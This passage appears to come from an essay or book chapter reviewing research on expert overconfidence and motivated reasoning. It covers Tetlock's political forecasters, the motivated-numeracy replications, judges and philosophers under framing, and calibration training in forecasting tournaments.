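Huffman and colleagues interpret this as motivated reasoning, in which people distort the memory because they want to think well of themselves, then base their predictions on it. The data fit that account but can't establish it, because the study measured memory and prediction at the same time and changed neither. Overconfidence might instead cause the false memory, if a manager who has forgotten the number reconstructs it from a high opinion of their own ability.

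Biased memory can't be the only reason feedback fails to correct overconfidence. The competitive bridge players remembered their past results without bias and still overestimated how well they would do. Chess players can look up their exact rating, and many still claim to be better than that rating indicates.

To help distinguish between the explanations, the company could show half of its managers their past rankings just before they make a prediction. If false memories cause the overconfidence, it should shrink in that group. If the managers are more like the chess players, they will still expect to beat their record.

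## Check whether the expert is rewarded for accuracy or for argument

The store managers misremembered their rankings, but at least the company paid them for results. Many experts earn their living by persuading people. A newspaper columnist needs readers and a party's economist has to make the party's case, and neither loses much if a judgment later proves false. Both work in an argumentative domain, a field where people defend their judgments by argument and seldom get a clear outcome that shows who was right.

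This check involves finding out who decides whether the expert succeeds, and whether those people ever learn how the expert's judgments turned out. A bridge player is scored on the result of each hand, but a commentator's reputation depends on an audience that has usually stopped paying attention by the time the outcome is known.

### Political experts and their failed forecasts

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, describes a study that checked experts' forecasts against what happened. Tetlock asked 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics to estimate the probability of events such as a change of government. Most questions had three possible answers: no change, or a change in either direction. Over nearly two decades, the experts gave more than 80,000 probabilities.

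The experts predicted poorly. Events they had called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and about a quarter of the events they had called nearly certain did not happen. Simple rules that extrapolated recent trends were more accurate. Specialists did hardly better in their own field than experts from other fields who only followed the news.

An expert's style of thinking predicted accuracy better than credentials did. Tetlock's "hedgehogs" explained most things with one big idea, while his "foxes" drew on many smaller ideas and changed their minds more readily. Foxes made better forecasts. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own specialty, worse than hedgehogs forecasting outside theirs. This is some of the most direct evidence that extra knowledge can make judgment worse, at least in people who already have a theory to protect. The experts journalists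 sought out most were also more overconfident than their less famous colleagues.

Tetlock then went back to experts whose forecasts had failed. Some argued that they had almost been right. Those who had expected Communist hardliners to keep control of the Soviet Union, for example, could say that the coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded. Others said that the event they predicted would still happen, or that an unforeseeable shock had upset a sound forecast. A few said that they had made the right mistake, because overestimating a dangerous rival is safer than underestimating one.

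Any of these defences may be true in a given case, but the experts used them selectively, which suggests bias. Those whose forecasts came true seldom remarked that they had nearly been wrong. Tetlock had also asked some experts in advance how much a failed forecast should lower their confidence in the theory behind it. When the forecast failed, their confidence fell by much less than they had said it should.

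The study can't show that the experts' rewards caused any of this, because television producers may prefer people who are already overconfident. But few of these experts had worked for anyone who counted their wrong predictions, as Tetlock did and as the organisers of forecasting tournaments do now.

### What political knowledge does to fairness

Tetlock's experts differed from the public in many ways besides knowledge. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) focused on knowledge by comparing better and worse informed students at an American university. Its two experiments, with 126 and 136 students, were about affirmative action and gun control. Taber and Lodge sorted the students into thirds by their scores on a 17-question politics quiz, with items such as what share of Congress can override a presidential veto.

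In one task, students chose eight arguments to read from a board of 16. Before choosing an argument, they could see only which organisation it came from, and the researchers had told them each organisation's position. The researchers also told them to be even-handed, because they would have to explain the issue to other students. The most knowledgeable third nonetheless took 70% to 75% of their arguments from groups that agreed with them. Well-informed opponents of gun control, for example, typically read six arguments from their own side and two from the other.

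In another task, everyone read the same four arguments for a policy and four against it, and rated how strong each was. Knowledgeable students and those with strong views spent four to seven seconds (25% to 50%) longer on an argument they disagreed with. In the second experiment, students listed their thoughts, which showed that they spent the extra time mostly thinking of objections. All students did this to some extent, but the knowledgeable ones did it more.

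After reading a balanced set of arguments, the most knowledgeable third of people became 27% more extreme in their views on affirmative action. Balanced arguments should, if anything, moderate people's views.

This is good evidence that knowledge can give people objections to unwelcome arguments, but it is weaker than its fame suggests. Each third contained only about 20 students per issue. Knowledge made less difference for gun control than for affirmative action. In the first experiment, the least and most knowledgeable students rated gun-control arguments with equal bias, and in the second, the difference between them was of borderline statistical significance. The prior-belief objection applies too, since a well-informed student may have had better reasons to doubt the other side. Taber and Lodge accept that some of what they call bias could be reasonable scepticism.

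The least knowledgeable students showed less bias, but that doesn't mean uninformed people are fairer. These students held views about as extreme as anyone's, and Taber and Lodge think they showed less bias because they were less able and less willing to defend those views. Also, knowing how Congress works doesn't make someone an expert on affirmative action, so the experiments measure how politically informed citizens argue, and specialists may argue differently.

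### The motivated-numeracy experiment

A better-known experiment replaced political knowledge with skill at arithmetic. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question test of numeracy, which is the ability to reason with numbers and the habit of doing so. They then showed each person one small table of invented results. For some people, the table was about whether a skin cream helped a rash. For others, it was about whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime, and one version looked like this:

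| | Cities where crime rose | Cities where crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Banned concealed handguns | 223 | 75 |
| No ban | 107 | 21 |

The ban looks harmful at a glance because crime rose in 223 of the cities that had one. People have to compare proportions to get the right answer. Crime rose in 75% of the cities with a ban and 84% of those without, so cities with a ban did better. A second version swapped the column headings, which reversed both the first impression and the right answer. The researchers also swapped the headings in the skin cream problem.

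Overall, 59% of answers were wrong. On the skin cream question, 75% of the people in the top tenth for numeracy answered correctly, and their politics made no difference. On the gun control question, only 57% of the top tenth answered correctly.

Politics explained the drop. Among people who answered seven of the nine numeracy questions correctly, those whose side the figures supported were 45 percentage points more likely to read them correctly than those whose side they contradicted. Among people who answered only three correctly, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues called this pattern motivated numeracy.

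Their explanation is that people work through the numbers when they dislike the answer they see at first glance, which doesn't require anyone to distort a number. A numerate liberal looks at the table above, sees that the ban seems to have failed, dislikes that answer and works out the proportions. A numerate conservative could do the same arithmetic but has no reason to, because the table seems to show the expected answer.

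Kahan and colleagues also explain why so few people have a reason to be accurate. One citizen's opinion about gun control or the climate has no noticeable effect on crime or the weather, so that citizen loses nothing by being wrong. But someone who disagrees with friends can lose their trust, and sometimes business. On this view, people with more skill face the same pressure to fit in and are better equipped to do it. The pressure arises only when people treat the answer to a factual question as a sign of loyalty to their group, which is rare. Americans don't divide by party, for example, over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections.

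The main estimate was imprecise. The gap was 20 points wider among numerate people, but the margin of error was 16 points either way, so the true difference could have been as small as four points.

### How much of the claim survives

Other researchers have repeated the experiment many times, and most have not found that numeracy widens the gap. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) found that people generally favoured their own side, but that more numerate people did so no more than others. A 2021 replication by Emil Persson and colleagues, with 3,000 people, also found no general effect of numeracy on political bias. *I'll See It When I Believe It* (Nurse and Grant, 2019) did reproduce the effect in Australia, using figures on climate change. A few studies had mixed results, including *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* (Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues,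 2021).

Kahan and Ellen Peters replied that the failed replications might have used samples that were too small or too unlike the American public. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand designed their 2023 study, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, to address this objection. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population, after one of the original researchers had confirmed that the panel was good enough. They kept the original numbers in the table and published their analysis plan in advance. Each person saw a table about one of five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

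People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. Numerate people were more accurate, and numeracy helped them almost exactly as much when the answer suited their politics as when it didn't. On gun control, the original topic, the less numerate people showed more bias. People in the lower half for numeracy were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited them, compared with 2 points for people in the upper half. That difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that numeracy protects people from bias, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that numeracy makes bias worse.

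Stagnaro and colleagues also asked people beforehand for their opinions on the issue. Controlling for these opinions reduced the political effect only from 9.3 points to 8.1, so prior beliefs alone did not explain why people leaned toward their own side.

In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) tested 1,000 American adults and again found no motivated numeracy when they classified people by party and ideology. When they classified people by what they already believed about guns and crime, numeracy did help more with figures that matched those beliefs than with figures that contradicted them. But they found the same thing for the skin cream, which no political group cares about. Some numerate people seem to have checked the figures harder when the figures surprised them, which need not involve loyalty. Yu and Opfer hadn't planned this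 analysis, and Stagnaro and colleagues had looked for the same pattern in a larger sample without finding it.

The same split between total error and directional bias appears outside the original task. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024) found that more numerate people made smaller errors overall, but numeracy was unrelated to how far their errors leaned toward what they already thought.

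Most of this research supports a modest version of the original finding. People tend to read difficult figures in favour of their own side, though *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) found no political lean among 1,114 people who read tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns. Skill with numbers makes people more accurate, including about unwelcome results. The famous part of the claim, that skill makes the bias bigger, has failed most tests, so it isn't a reliable way to predict how a statistician will read a table.

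Presenting evidence more clearly may help more than improving the reader's reasoning. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (2025), Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues gave people a similar table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism. Showing the table again with instructions for working out the answer reduced the bias only slightly, while printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially. Yu and Opfer drew the figures as lines instead, and accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, though the gain was no larger on the political question than on the skin cream question.

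### Philosophers and irrelevant details

Someone skilled at reading a table can find the right answer and check it, but moral philosophers spend their careers on questions that have no right answer. They are trained to argue, and earlier research found them unusually good at resisting tempting wrong answers to simple puzzles.

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether this skill protects philosophers from being swayed by irrelevant details. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, with 921 people who had graduate degrees in other subjects.

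One test concerned a disease that would kill 800 people. Some participants chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one in four chance of saving everybody. Others read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so the safe one meant 600 people would die. The descriptions are equivalent, but people tend to prefer the safe programme when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. Psychologists call this a framing effect.

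The other test used the trolley problem, which nearly every philosopher knows. A runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one case, someone can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, someone can stop it only by pushing a hiker into its path. Participants rated how good or bad each action was, and the researchers varied which case came first.

Framing and order substantially affected the philosophers' answers, as much as they affected the comparison group's. Half of all participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, but this didn't reduce the effects. Already knowing the trolley problem, having held a stable opinion about it, or claiming expertise on the issue didn't reduce them either. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later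 studies have confirmed these findings.

This bias isn't motivated reasoning, because nobody has a stake in whether the hiker comes first or second. Training has left it unchanged, in a field where philosophers never see an outcome that would show them the order of the cases decided their verdict. Experts who also want a particular answer could well do worse, but the experiment doesn't test that.

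An earlier experiment by the same researchers comes closer to showing rationalization. It tested whether the order of the cases also changed which general principles people accepted afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect. People who see the hiker first are more likely to judge the two cases alike, and philosophers who saw the hiker first were then more likely to reject the doctrine, which distinguishes the cases. It seems that the order settled their verdict and they chose a principle to match. Other academics did not adjust this principle, but they did adjust one about harmful acts and omissions, which the philosophers did not. Schwitzgebel and Cushman regard these results as tentative, and the results don't show that philosophers rationalize more than other people.

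### How evidence can strengthen a false belief

Hedgehogs kept believing their theories after seeing years of evidence against them. The economists Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag showed in *First Impressions Matter* (1999) how this can happen to someone who takes in every piece of evidence and makes only one kind of mistake.

In their model, a person is choosing between two hypotheses, one of which is true. Signals arrive one at a time, and each points to the true hypothesis with probability t, which is more than one half. The person always reads a signal correctly if it agrees with their current belief. If it disagrees, with probability q they misread it as agreeing. They don't know they do this, so they count every misread signal as genuine support.

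Suppose the person's current belief is false. A signal will really support it with probability 1 − t. A signal will point to the truth with probability t, and the person will misread it a fraction q of the time. Adding the two gives:

Chance that a signal seems to support the false belief = 1 − t + qt

This is more than one half when q is greater than 1 − 1/(2t). The false belief then gains more apparent support than it loses, and further evidence tends to make the person surer of it. q has to exceed one third if signals are right 75% of the time, and about 0.47 if they are right 95% of the time.

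Even above that threshold, many people escape, because an early run of good evidence can make them undecided again. If t = 0.75 and q = 0.5, a person who starts with no opinion and reads signals correctly until they form one has a one in four chance of being misled by the first signal. They then read 62.5% of signals as supporting their false belief, whereas a person with a true belief reads 87.5% as supporting it. By a standard result about random walks, if a belief gains support with probability p, where p is more than one half, the chance of never becoming undecided again is 2 − 1/p. That chance is 0.4 for the false belief and about 0.86 for the true one. The wrong and right endings are therefore in the ratio 0.25 × 0.4 to 0.75 × 0.86, so about 13% of such people end up permanently wrong.

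| How often each signal is right (t) | Misreading needed to entrench a false belief (q) | Share who stay wrong for good if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | more than 0.17 | 34% |
| 75% | more than 0.33 | 13% |
| 95% | more than 0.47 | 0.5% |

Clear evidence therefore protects people even if their reading habits don't improve.

The model has no variable for skill. The claim that skill raises q only where the evidence is ambiguous is an interpretation, not a result that Rabin and Schrag proved. Even a clever person can't explain away a rain gauge reading, but a historian can think of more reasons than a student why a failed coup fits the theory after all. Skill should also raise t, since experts notice more, and the two effects can work against each other. A novice whose signals are right 60% of the time and who misreads 10% of the unwelcome ones is below the 17% threshold for that accuracy,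 and so will eventually get to the truth. An expert whose signals are right 75% of the time but who explains away 40% of the unwelcome ones is above the corresponding threshold of 33%, and about 7% of such experts will never get there.

This interpretation fits the evidence reasonably well. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own field, where the evidence was ambiguous and they had the most to say about it. Numeracy didn't increase bias when people read a table with a definite answer. Printing the percentages reduced bias, although that experiment tested readers in general, not skilled readers in particular. A proper test would give experts and novices the same evidence in a clear form and an ambiguous form, and check whether the experts are less biased than the novices when the evidence is clear and more biased when it is ambiguous.

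In the model, people misread evidence because of what they already believe, not because of what they are paid to say, so even an expert who wants only the truth can get stuck misreading it. Paying the expert to argue probably makes this worse, because an advocate practises answering unwelcome evidence every day.

### Judges who disagree about politics but agree about law

No measurement shows judges that they have misread a statute, the way a rain gauge shows forecasters that they were wrong about rain. If such feedback were the only thing that could keep experts honest, judges should be among the most biased. About three-quarters of Americans believe that judges' personal politics influence their decisions.

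*"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested this belief on 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Participants decided whether someone in a short case had broken a statute. The researchers varied a legally irrelevant but politically charged detail. In one case, an officer had disclosed information to a family-counselling centre that was either pro-choice or opposed to abortion.

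The public's answers depended on the centre's position on abortion. Kahan and colleagues report that when the centre was pro-choice, 52% of people with egalitarian and individualist values and 53% of people with hierarchical and communitarian values thought the officer had broken the law. When the centre opposed abortion, the figure for the egalitarian individualists rose to 60%, and the gap between the two groups widened. Another case, about littering, divided the public more sharply.

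The judges' and lawyers' values had no such influence on their answers, while law students were only modestly less biased than the public. But on questions such as the risks of climate change and legal marijuana, the judges disagreed along the same political lines as everybody else. Their resistance to bias extended only to legal reasoning, much as the St. Louis forecasters were skilled at predicting rain at a point but not over an area.

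Kahan and colleagues credit training and experience. They borrow the term "situation sense" from the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn for a lawyer's trained ability to notice the features of a case that matter and ignore the rest. If they are right, a profession can provide some of the correction that outcomes provide in other fields. Lawyers learn from teachers who mark down bad legal arguments, and then practise before courts that reject them. A judge who ignores a statute risks a reversal on appeal and the contempt of colleagues. These pressures reward reasoning that lawyers of any party would accept, though they don't show who is right in the way that rain shows whether a forecast was right.

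The experiment doesn't show which part of a legal career matters, or whether the career matters at all. The students and the judges were different people, and those who can't put their politics aside may be less likely to become judges. The judges agreed with one another, but their shared answer might have been wrong, and James Shanteau's review of professions put court judges among the poor performers. Judges who resist partisan bias can still have other biases. Kahneman and Klein mention research by Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich as an example of intuitive errors carrying over into the law.

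The result may also not apply to all cases. Other researchers have found that judges' ideologies predict their decisions in real cases. Kahan and colleagues object that these studies include only disputes that people chose to take to court, and that some statutes call for moral judgment, so judges may properly draw on their values. The objection is sound, but it also limits their own result. Disputes that reach the highest courts tend to be those where the law is unclear, which gives a skilled lawyer the most room to justify either side. It is more reasonable to expect a judge to ignore politics in a routine question of statutory interpretation than in a constitutional case that has already divided the lower courts.

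Like the judges, philosophers have long training and critical colleagues, and the order of examples still affected their judgments. But the two studies measured different biases. The judges had to ignore a political detail, which legal training specifically teaches people to do, whereas philosophers seldom find out in a seminar that the order of the examples changed someone's mind.

### One-sided arguers who test each other

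Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved mainly for finding arguments that persuade others and for judging the arguments others offer, and that people who worry about one-sided reasoning have mistaken its purpose. On this view, someone trying to persuade should look for points in their own favour, as a barrister does. Listeners provide the check, because people are much more critical of other people's arguments than of their own. If each side makes its best case and criticises the other's, the group can reach the truth without everyone having to argue both sides alone.

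Mercier and Sperber's favourite evidence is a puzzle with four cards, which show E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People have to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Most people pick E and 4, the cards that could confirm the rule. The right choice is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. About one person in ten solves the puzzle alone, but in one experiment that Mercier and Sperber cite, about three-quarters of small groups solved it.

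The card puzzle is a favourable case because anyone who sees the answer can prove it to the others in a sentence. On abortion or affirmative action, no such proof exists, and a group may never reach agreement. Mercier and Sperber also say that for discussion to help, the members have to disagree at the start and want the right answer more than they want to win. If they all agree, nobody looks for flaws in the reasoning, and discussion usually makes their shared view more extreme. When Taber and Lodge let students choose what to read, the best-informed mostly chose to read people who agreed with them.

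This reply therefore defends some institutions well, but individual experts less well. Taber and Lodge name peer review and double-blind experiments as safeguards that limit the harm from scientists' attachment to their own theories, and ordinary political argument has nothing like them. A client who consults a single expert gets only the half of the process that produces a one-sided case. The client could supply the other half by showing that expert's reasons to an equally skilled expert who expects the opposite conclusion, and asking each of them which of the other's points they can't answer.

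## Supplying feedback where the job gives none

Two experts can criticise each other's reasons for years without finding out who is right. Forecasts can help settle the disagreement if events can contradict them. An organiser turns the experts' claims into questions whose answers will become known, asks for a probability on each, scores the forecasts with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, and shows the experts their scores. Repeating this with new questions gives the experts the kind of regular feedback that weather forecasters get.

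### Turning claims into questions

A commentator who says that sanctions are weakening a government can defend the claim whatever happens. It is much harder to explain away a wrong answer to a specific question, such as whether the country's official inflation rate will be above 30% on 31 December. The commentator can still say afterwards that inflation was the wrong measure, so it helps if people on both sides agree in advance on questions where they expect different answers.

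The largest test of the procedure was a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, held from 2011 to 2015. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) explains how IARPA chose the questions. Each had to matter to policy and have an unambiguous answer, usually within a year. IARPA avoided events that looked less than 10% or more than 90% likely, because they were too easy to predict. One question asked whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011.

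Much of what experts write is not a forecast that can be scored. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, found 3,881 judgments in about six years of reports from one Canadian intelligence unit. A quarter explained events instead of predicting them, and another 15% were predictions that applied only if something else happened first. Some of the rest were too vague to score. Only 1,562, or 40%, had both a numerical probability and a clear outcome.

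Organisers need numerical forecasts because people interpret words so differently. In a survey reported in *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017), undergraduates thought "likely" could plausibly cover a range of 46 percentage points. Even the tournament's best forecasters gave it a range of 33 points.

Expressing judgments in numbers doesn't by itself make people less biased. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Jeffrey Friedman (2025) had some security officials answer in words and others in percentages, and both groups were overconfident. Statements that officials called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

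Friedman also found an error that a better question format can prevent. Half of the officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance of the reverse. The two averages should add up to no more than 100%, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110%. People seem to find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. Moore and colleagues' forecasters had to give every possible outcome a probability and make the total 100%, so they could not make this error.

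### What one round of scores can teach

In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), *Training for calibration*, people made 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after every session. They became considerably better calibrated, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. The training helped modestly on several related tasks but not on two others.

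Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suggest that people had learned to make simple adjustments to the numbers they reported. Someone who discovers that only 75% of their "90%" answers are right can say "75%" from then on, without understanding any of the questions better. This adjustment is still useful to a client, and people can learn it in one session. But it will be wrong if the next task is easier or harder than the one they learned it on.

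Some of the benefit of calibration training can carry over to a different subject. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of general training modestly reduced their overconfidence and improved their Brier scores.

### The Good Judgment Project

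Philip Tetlock, who had found that political experts predicted poorly, helped lead the Good Judgment Project, a university team in the IARPA tournament. In the first three years, 2,860 volunteers made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions. The researchers randomly chose who would get an hour of online training and who would work in an online team of about 15.

The training warned against overconfidence and taught people to start from a comparison class, a set of similar past cases. For example, to judge whether a president will fall from power this year, a forecaster would first ask how often presidents in similar positions have fallen. Moore and colleagues compared people's confidence in the outcome they thought most likely with how often that outcome happened.

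| Condition | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training reduced overconfidence mostly by lowering confidence. Teams made people more accurate, but team members were also slightly more confident, so the reduction in overconfidence was not statistically clear for teams without training.

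All of these forecasters could see their Brier scores, so the table shows how much training and teamwork add to scored practice but can't show the effect of the scores themselves. People who had only the scores were 4.3 points overconfident, which is very little by the standards of this research. But they were also keen volunteers who could follow the news, skip questions and revise their forecasts, and any of these could have helped keep their overconfidence low.

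Forecasting for another year seems to have added little accuracy. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, compared newcomers with people who had already forecast for at least a season. Among those without training, the veterans did no better than the newcomers in the second year and slightly worse in the third. Training that took less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6% to 12% in each of four years, and the benefit lasted through a season of about nine months.

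People who made more forecasts per question were more accurate, which Chang and colleagues interpret as a benefit of focused practice. But people who revise a forecast can also use newer information, which would make them more accurate without making them better at forecasting. The researchers didn't assign people to revise more often, so those who did may have been more diligent and better at forecasting to begin with.

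It is also unclear which part of the training works. In the first year, one group learned about probability and another learned to imagine different scenarios and question their assumptions, and both improved by about the same amount. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts based on comparison classes were the most accurate, but this may be because comparison classes are easier to find for predictable events. The principles about politics, such as knowing the powerful players, had no clear link with accuracy.

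The project also put the top 2% of forecasters each year into elite teams, which it called tracking. Mellers and colleagues (2014) reported that training, teams and tracking all improved calibration and discrimination. The "superforecasters" in the elite teams stayed ahead in later years, so their first results were not just luck. But because the researchers picked them for their accuracy, it is hard to say how much they gained from working together.

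Forecasters still made errors after three years of scores. Moore and colleagues found that confidence and accuracy rose together as each question neared its closing date, but confidence was always a little too high. Forecasters were right only 84% of the time when they were completely certain, compared with 90% when they were 95% sure. The worst of these forecasts came soon after a question opened. Forecasters' ratings of their own expertise on a question were also only weakly related to their accuracy and calibration.

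### Whether good forecasters are good at other things

In a 2017 study, Mellers and colleagues gave superforecasters, ordinary forecasters and undergraduates reasoning problems unrelated to world events. In one, a doctor had to decide whether to order a test that could not change the treatment. The right answer is no, and 71% of superforecasters gave it, compared with 63% of ordinary forecasters and 38% of undergraduates.

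Another problem gave the figures needed to work out how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. It was much like the question that American doctors had answered badly. 40% of superforecasters got it right, compared with 18% of ordinary forecasters and 11% of undergraduates. The superforecasters who got it wrong were about as far off as everyone else.

Forecasting skill therefore goes along with better reasoning on other problems, though most superforecasters still failed the cancer problem. Forecasting practice may not be why they reasoned better, because superforecasters score higher than other forecasters on intelligence tests, and the ordinary forecasters in this comparison had worked alone without training. All of the problems with a correct answer could be solved by calculation or logic, so the results give little evidence of how superforecasters would handle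 a moral dispute.

### Why two studies of security professionals disagree

Friedman surveyed officials from more than 40 countries who were studying at four military colleges. Most were military officers, and the rest were civilians such as diplomats and intelligence staff. One question was how likely it was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Mandel and Barnes examined forecasts that Canadian analysts had made as part of their job, and got a very different result.

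| | Friedman | Mandel and Barnes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,894 officials | 15 analysts |
| Judgments | 63,130 | 1,514 |
| Task | Quick survey, mostly about present facts | Forecasts in reports on the analysts' own region |
| Review by others | None | Managers, often other experts |
| Brier score | 0.280 | 0.074 |
| Main error | Strong overconfidence | Mild underconfidence |

When Friedman's officials said 90%, they were right 57% of the time. About two-thirds of them would have had a better Brier score if they had answered 50% to every question. They could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. They were about as overconfident as members of the public who took one of the same surveys, so their careers had not made them better calibrated on this task.

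The Canadian analysts put 94% of their forecasts on the correct side of 50%. The senior analysts were better than the junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, but they were just as underconfident. They were unlike the economists, whose confidence rose along with their accuracy.

Mandel and Barnes think the analysts were careful because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and to sceptical readers in government. In support of this, the analysts were most underconfident on important questions and hard ones, although hard questions usually make people overconfident. The forecasts had also gone through several people before anyone scored them, so they reflect the judgment of an organisation more than that of 15 individuals.

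The difference may be due more to the questions than to the people. The analysts' Brier score corresponds to a skill score of about 0.69, well above the National Weather Service's 0.47 for next-day rain. Middle Eastern politics is unlikely to be more predictable than tomorrow's weather, so many of the forecasts were probably easy. One forecast was that two countries were very unlikely to start a war within six months. As Mandel wrote in Policy Options, it is difficult to be overconfident when you are right most of the time.

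A later study of about 2,000 more Canadian forecasts, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found no sign that easy topics were the main reason for the good results. Forecasts highlighted as key judgments were as good as the others. But this compares forecasts within the same reports, so it doesn't show that they were as hard as Friedman's questions.

The same people can be overconfident on one task and underconfident on another, even when nobody will hold them to account for their answers. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, gave 70 Canadian analysts a quick test, outside their normal work, about the populations of large cities. The analysts were overconfident when they gave ranges that should have contained the true figure 90% of the time. They were underconfident when they judged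 whether one city was larger than another, and got 80% of those questions right.

This doesn't rule out a benefit from review. An intelligence unit could measure any benefit by having analysts write down a probability when they first read a question, again after their research and again after their manager's comments. If the first numbers resemble Friedman's and the last resemble Mandel and Barnes's, the unit would also learn which stage accounted for the change.

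### When caution passes for learning

Before the survey, Friedman gave a randomly chosen group of officials a short explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been. They spent an average of two minutes on it, and their Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who had not seen it (lower is better). About 91% of the improvement came from officials being less certain. Even the officials who read the explanation did worse on average than they would have by always answering 50%. Each official took only one survey, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

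Becoming more cautious helps only people who are overconfident. Suppose two experts each say 90%, and one is right 57% of the time and the other 95%. If both say 60% instead, the overconfident expert's Brier score improves from 0.35 to 0.25, but the other's worsens from 0.05 to 0.17. Friedman advises officials to treat outcomes they think likely as closer to 60% than 90%. Mandel and Barnes found that their analysts needed the opposite correction. Changing 75% to 90%, and 90% to 100%, along with similar changes at the low end, cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They chose this correction to suit the same forecasts, so it would probably help less with new ones.

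Kelly and Mandel's analysts show what can go wrong. After the first test, they took a three-to-four-hour commercial course with six practice tests and feedback on each. The course taught them to check a stated probability by imagining a bet. Someone who is 80% sure chooses between winning $1,000 if their answer is right and winning $1,000 on a wheel that pays out 80% of the time. If they prefer the wheel, 80% is too high. The course also had them assume their answer was wrong and think of reasons why.

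After the course, the analysts were much less overconfident about ranges, but even more underconfident about which city was larger. Those who improved most on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered confidence generally instead of teaching the analysts when to be confident, though it would have looked very successful if they had tested only the ranges.

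Feedback on diagnoses can have a similar effect. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, residents who received feedback were no better calibrated than those who did not. They were less confident mainly about the diagnoses they got right, where doctors most need confidence.

*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018) warns that general instructions to avoid overconfidence may just make analysts underconfident and their reports less informative. An organiser can check for this by including easy questions as well as hard ones, because people who have learned to judge their own knowledge should become more confident where they were too timid. Scoring discrimination separately also helps, because moving every probability closer to 50% doesn't improve it. The Good Judgment Project's training improved discrimination as well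 as calibration.

### Answering for results or for reasoning

An organisation also has to decide whether to judge forecasters by their accuracy (outcome accountability) or by how they reached their forecasts (process accountability). Laboratory research has mostly favoured process accountability, because people who have to answer for results can become anxious, think less carefully and stick to failing plans. But most of those experiments lasted a single session, which gave people little chance to learn from results.

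In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues compared outcome and process accountability over ten months of the tournament's fourth year. They gave 1,850 people the same training and randomly assigned them to one kind of accountability or both. Half of the process score came from habits associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts and reading relevant news. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of how useful each person's written reasons were.

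The researchers averaged the forecasts in each group and scored the averages. On a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better, the outcome group scored 0.277, the group judged on both outcome and process scored 0.297, and the process group scored 0.330. Everyone found out how the questions had resolved, so the outcome group's advantage came from being judged on the results rather than from knowing more about them.

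People in the process group had to write reasons that others found useful, and their explanations did more to improve other people's forecasts. An organisation that relies on shared knowledge may therefore want to reward both process and outcomes. The experiment tested only one way of scoring process, and a better one might have worked as well as scoring outcomes.

Process accountability is also more attractive when there are few outcomes to count. A perfectly calibrated expert who gives ten independent events a 70% chance each still has about a 15% chance of being right on five or fewer. Paying that expert by results would mostly reward luck. But scoring experts on their reasons partly rewards them for persuading the people who read those reasons, and where no outcomes ever arrive, nothing corrects the readers if they are wrong.

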